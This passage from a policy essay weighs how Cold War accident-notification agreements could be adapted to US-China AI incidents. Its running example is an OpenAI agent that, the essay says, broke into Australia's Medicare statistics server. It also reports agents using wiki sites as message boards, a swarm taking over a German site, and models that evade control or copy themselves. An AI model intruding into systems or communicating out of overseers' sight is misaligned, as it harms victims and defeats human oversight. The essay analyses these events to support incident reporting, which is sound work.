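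The two countries might at least agree on which dangers the safeguards should address. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the law covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control, and a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, lists similar risks. Parallel promises would also require the countries to share less of the technical detail that could help a rival build better military systems. But the promises would have to cover models inside the laboratory, since the agent in Australia was not a public product.

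A duty for each country to report its own AI accidents would require two reports, one from the company to its government and one from that government to the other. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies notify an agency quickly and keep reporting as the incident unfolds, and that the agency coordinate containment if necessary. The 1971 agreement did not provide for such updates. Officials who know that reports are normally corrected later have less reason to wait for certainty before sending the first one.

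The 1971 agreement also required the owner of a weapon to try to make it harmless. This could be easier with AI than with a missile in flight, because a developer can shut down an agent that runs on its own servers.

Article 3 required the state that saw something strange to notify the other. In the AI counterpart, a government whose hospital network is under attack would notify the country whose servers seem to be the source. Detection is much weaker for AI accidents than it was for missiles, because crews watched warning radars day and night for one kind of event, while nobody watches a public statistics website that closely. However, the message could achieve more, because a developer that learns the time and network address of an intrusion may be able to find the agent and stop it. In September 1983, Washington could only have replied that it had launched nothing.

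Advance notice of risky tests would probably be the hardest function to copy. Satellites can usually detect an unannounced missile launch, but an AI test happens inside a data centre and is not supposed to affect anything outside it, so a rival could not tell when a company had failed to announce one. An honest announcement of a large training run would also reveal the company's plans. Advance notice would not have helped Australia either, because research into medical spending is unlikely to have seemed dangerous enough to announce. Notice might still be worthwhile for exercises in which agents practise attacking computer networks, especially if it listed the addresses they would use.

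### Questions, channels and reviews

Governments can use the right to ask under Article 5 without agreeing on what counts as an incident. Of the functions that operate between governments, it is also the only one that might have shortened the first delay in Australia. If staff there had noticed odd traffic on 19 June and asked about it, OpenAI could have searched one morning's activity. Instead, its reviewers had to find the breach in August among what Information Age calls "billions" of training and test runs.

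A query about an accident is useful only if the other side answers it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, China's military refused a hotline call from the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues cite one researcher's explanation that people in the Chinese system try to avoid being blamed for a mistake or having to report it to their leaders. If this is right, one technical office's query to another about a server log should be easier to answer than a minister's call. The office receiving the query would also need the legal power to get an answer from the company.

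The Hotline was most successful as a tested channel, and such a channel depends very little on the technology that the messages concern. An AI version would need an office in each capital with people on duty, an agreed form for notices, and regular test messages. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. If a similar office had existed in Canberra, OpenAI's e-mail would not have gone unread for a day and a half.

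AI also adds a reason to prefer text. Shoker and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deepfake, an artificial imitation of a real person, might soon be able to hold a live conversation. A forged call from a foreign official could be dangerous in a crisis. A written message is much harder to forge if it is encrypted with keys that the two governments have exchanged by hand, as on the 1963 hotline.

Technical staff could review AI incidents every year, as naval officers did under the Incidents at Sea agreement. The reviews could include near misses, which are failures that almost caused harm. Aviation is another model, because international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sets out measures for assessing AI governance, includes near misses in what reporting systems should cover. Its measures also include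 records of how officials received and handled reports. That is a sensible test because, on paper, Australia already had an address where anyone could report a security problem, and an address alone doesn't show that officials handle the reports.

Navies could discuss their own ships, but an AI review would need company employees to attend or at least supply the facts. They may be reluctant to describe failures in front of a foreign government and possibly competitors. The meetings would therefore work best if each government collected the details first and brought only what the other side needed.

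### Where AI is unlike a bomb

Private ownership makes reporting harder but is not unique to AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* points out that companies already have to notify governments quickly about incidents in nuclear power, aviation and some hazardous biological research. Companies can also contact victims abroad without waiting for diplomats. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. The harder problem is that a company may worry more about being investigated at home than about damage to someone else's server, so a voluntary system is unlikely to be enough.

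Unlike a nuclear explosion, an AI incident can also stay hidden for weeks. Late notice is still useful, because it lets the victim repair the weakness and prevents a misunderstanding if traces of the intrusion turn up later. A secret bomber crash in Nebraska would not have alarmed Moscow, but logs of a break-in remain on the victim's computers, and somebody may read them when tensions are much higher. Finding old incidents takes effort and money. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, which uses about 7,000 specialized processors to go through 50,000 terabytes of data.

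A more serious objection, from an article in Lawfare, is that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. A government could describe an act of espionage as an accident with an AI agent, and the victim might have no way to tell. A good notice can remove some of the doubt by giving the victim something specific to check. In its e-mail to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, OpenAI wrote that its model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Johnson's 1967 message about the American carriers was useful for the same reason.

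But a matching file shows who was there without showing what they intended. The developer could hand over the agent's instructions and a log of its actions, though a suspicious government could reasonably call both forgeries. Timing may be better evidence of intent. A spy has little reason to reveal a useful hole in the victim's defences, so a notice is more believable if it arrives before the victim has detected anything.

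Software can also be copied, and the copies may keep running after the developer has switched off the original. This makes early warning more important, because it lets other countries block the addresses the agent uses and close the weaknesses it exploits. Infectious disease is a better comparison than a bomb. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that international health rules require a state to report any occurrence of smallpox or SARS, however few people are ill. By contrast, they read California's law as counting the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thief may have made many copies.

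Horowitz and Scharre discuss the possibility that machines will fight faster than people can follow, so that a small accident becomes a disaster before anyone can intervene. A message cannot stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but it could still persuade the injured government not to retaliate the next day. In Australia, the machine's part was over in a single morning, and the human part lasted another three months. If the exchange would be over by the next day, the remedy has to be a limit on what machines may do without a person, which no notification agreement can replace.

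Secrecy and liability are probably the main reasons companies stay quiet about accidents. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026) notes that Reuters had already reported how a swarm of them took over a German site. Similarly, Moscow probably learned of the American false alarm of 1979 from the press.

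A notice does not have to reveal how a model works. The published passages of OpenAI's five-paragraph e-mail to Australia describe the weakness in the server and what the model did there, but not how OpenAI built the model. For wider sharing, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests removing names, combining reports and restricting who may see them. These measures would help less between the United States and China than in most industries, because so few companies build the most advanced models that a reader could often guess which company was involved.

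Liability is harder to remove by careful wording. Australia is considering whether the breach broke its laws, and Antena 3 reports that OpenAI's legal team helped draft the e-mail. Lawyers in that position have good reason to advise delay. Legislators could reduce the problem by lowering penalties for companies that report quickly, or by barring courts from using a first notice as evidence of guilt. The victim could still use other evidence to claim compensation. Such protection would be unpopular after a serious accident, so legislators would do better to agree on it beforehand.

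### What would count as an incident?

No AI event is as easy to recognise as a nuclear detonation, and Shoker and colleagues left open which kinds of AI behaviour or misuse would count as an incident. However, the 1971 agreement's threshold, a possible risk of nuclear war, was also vague. A list of specific AI events could well be clearer.

Gomez and colleagues tested a set of eight criteria on ten real incidents and variations of them. Under the criteria, an incident leads to escalation if governments need to coordinate, to an alert if they should share information, and otherwise to no international action. Help with making a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights and loss of the developer's control are supposed to trigger escalation immediately, even if nobody has been harmed. Five incidents ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in no action.

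The two alerts concerned an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and an agent that acted against its developer's intentions. The Medicare breach resembles both, so it would probably have led to an alert as well. An assessor who thought that OpenAI had lost control of its agent could have justified escalation. The result depends heavily on which proposal one applies:

| Proposed trigger | Would the Medicare breach count? |
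|---|---|
| An agent gets into another country's websites without permission (Triolo, in VOA) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan, in VOA) | Probably not |
| The eight criteria of Gomez and colleagues | Probably as an alert |
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage (figures in California's law) | No |
| An event that could create a risk of nuclear war (1971 agreement) | No |

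A trigger based on harm seems too narrow, because it would have excluded a case in which an American company's software broke into a foreign government's server. A similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry during a dispute over Taiwan could alarm Beijing even if the agent read only statistics. Triolo's trigger would cover it, but would also produce many more messages. Most of them should go between technical offices, with only the most serious reaching a president.

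Gomez and colleagues also criticize laws that judge every incident separately. European rules require banks to combine computer failures that share a cause and assess the total. The same method would suit OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations. Many of those incidents may have been minor, but together they suggest a fault in how the company trained or contained its agents, and another government would have good reason to want to know about it.

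### Drones and other military systems

The criteria of Gomez and colleagues exclude military incidents because they defer to existing regulations, which also exclude them. One of their ten cases, which involved AI in military targeting, therefore ended in no action. A notification system based on civilian law would miss some of the accidents most likely to start a war.

The agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 would fill part of this gap. It would set rules for how drones and other autonomous craft behave near another country's forces, mainly at sea and in the air. States could also share information about where they planned to deploy such craft in disputed areas, and might set up a hotline for incidents. Advance notice is much more practical for these deployments than for tests in a data centre. A ship's crew can see whether a drone keeps its distance, as sailors could with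 a Soviet destroyer, even though outsiders cannot inspect the drone's program.

Some interest has come from China too. CNAS cites a February 2020 article by Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, that recommends confidence-building measures with the United States, including for military AI, and uses the Incidents at Sea agreement as an example. But the two countries already had agreements from 1998 and 2014 on encounters between their ships and aircraft, and dangerous incidents continued.

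Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that each side has its own reasons to follow, and they warn that countries may stop following rules when those reasons disappear. Before the First World War, the laws of naval warfare set out how a warship could stop and seize a merchant ship. A submarine had to surface to obey these laws, which made it easy to sink, so submarine commanders soon stopped obeying them.
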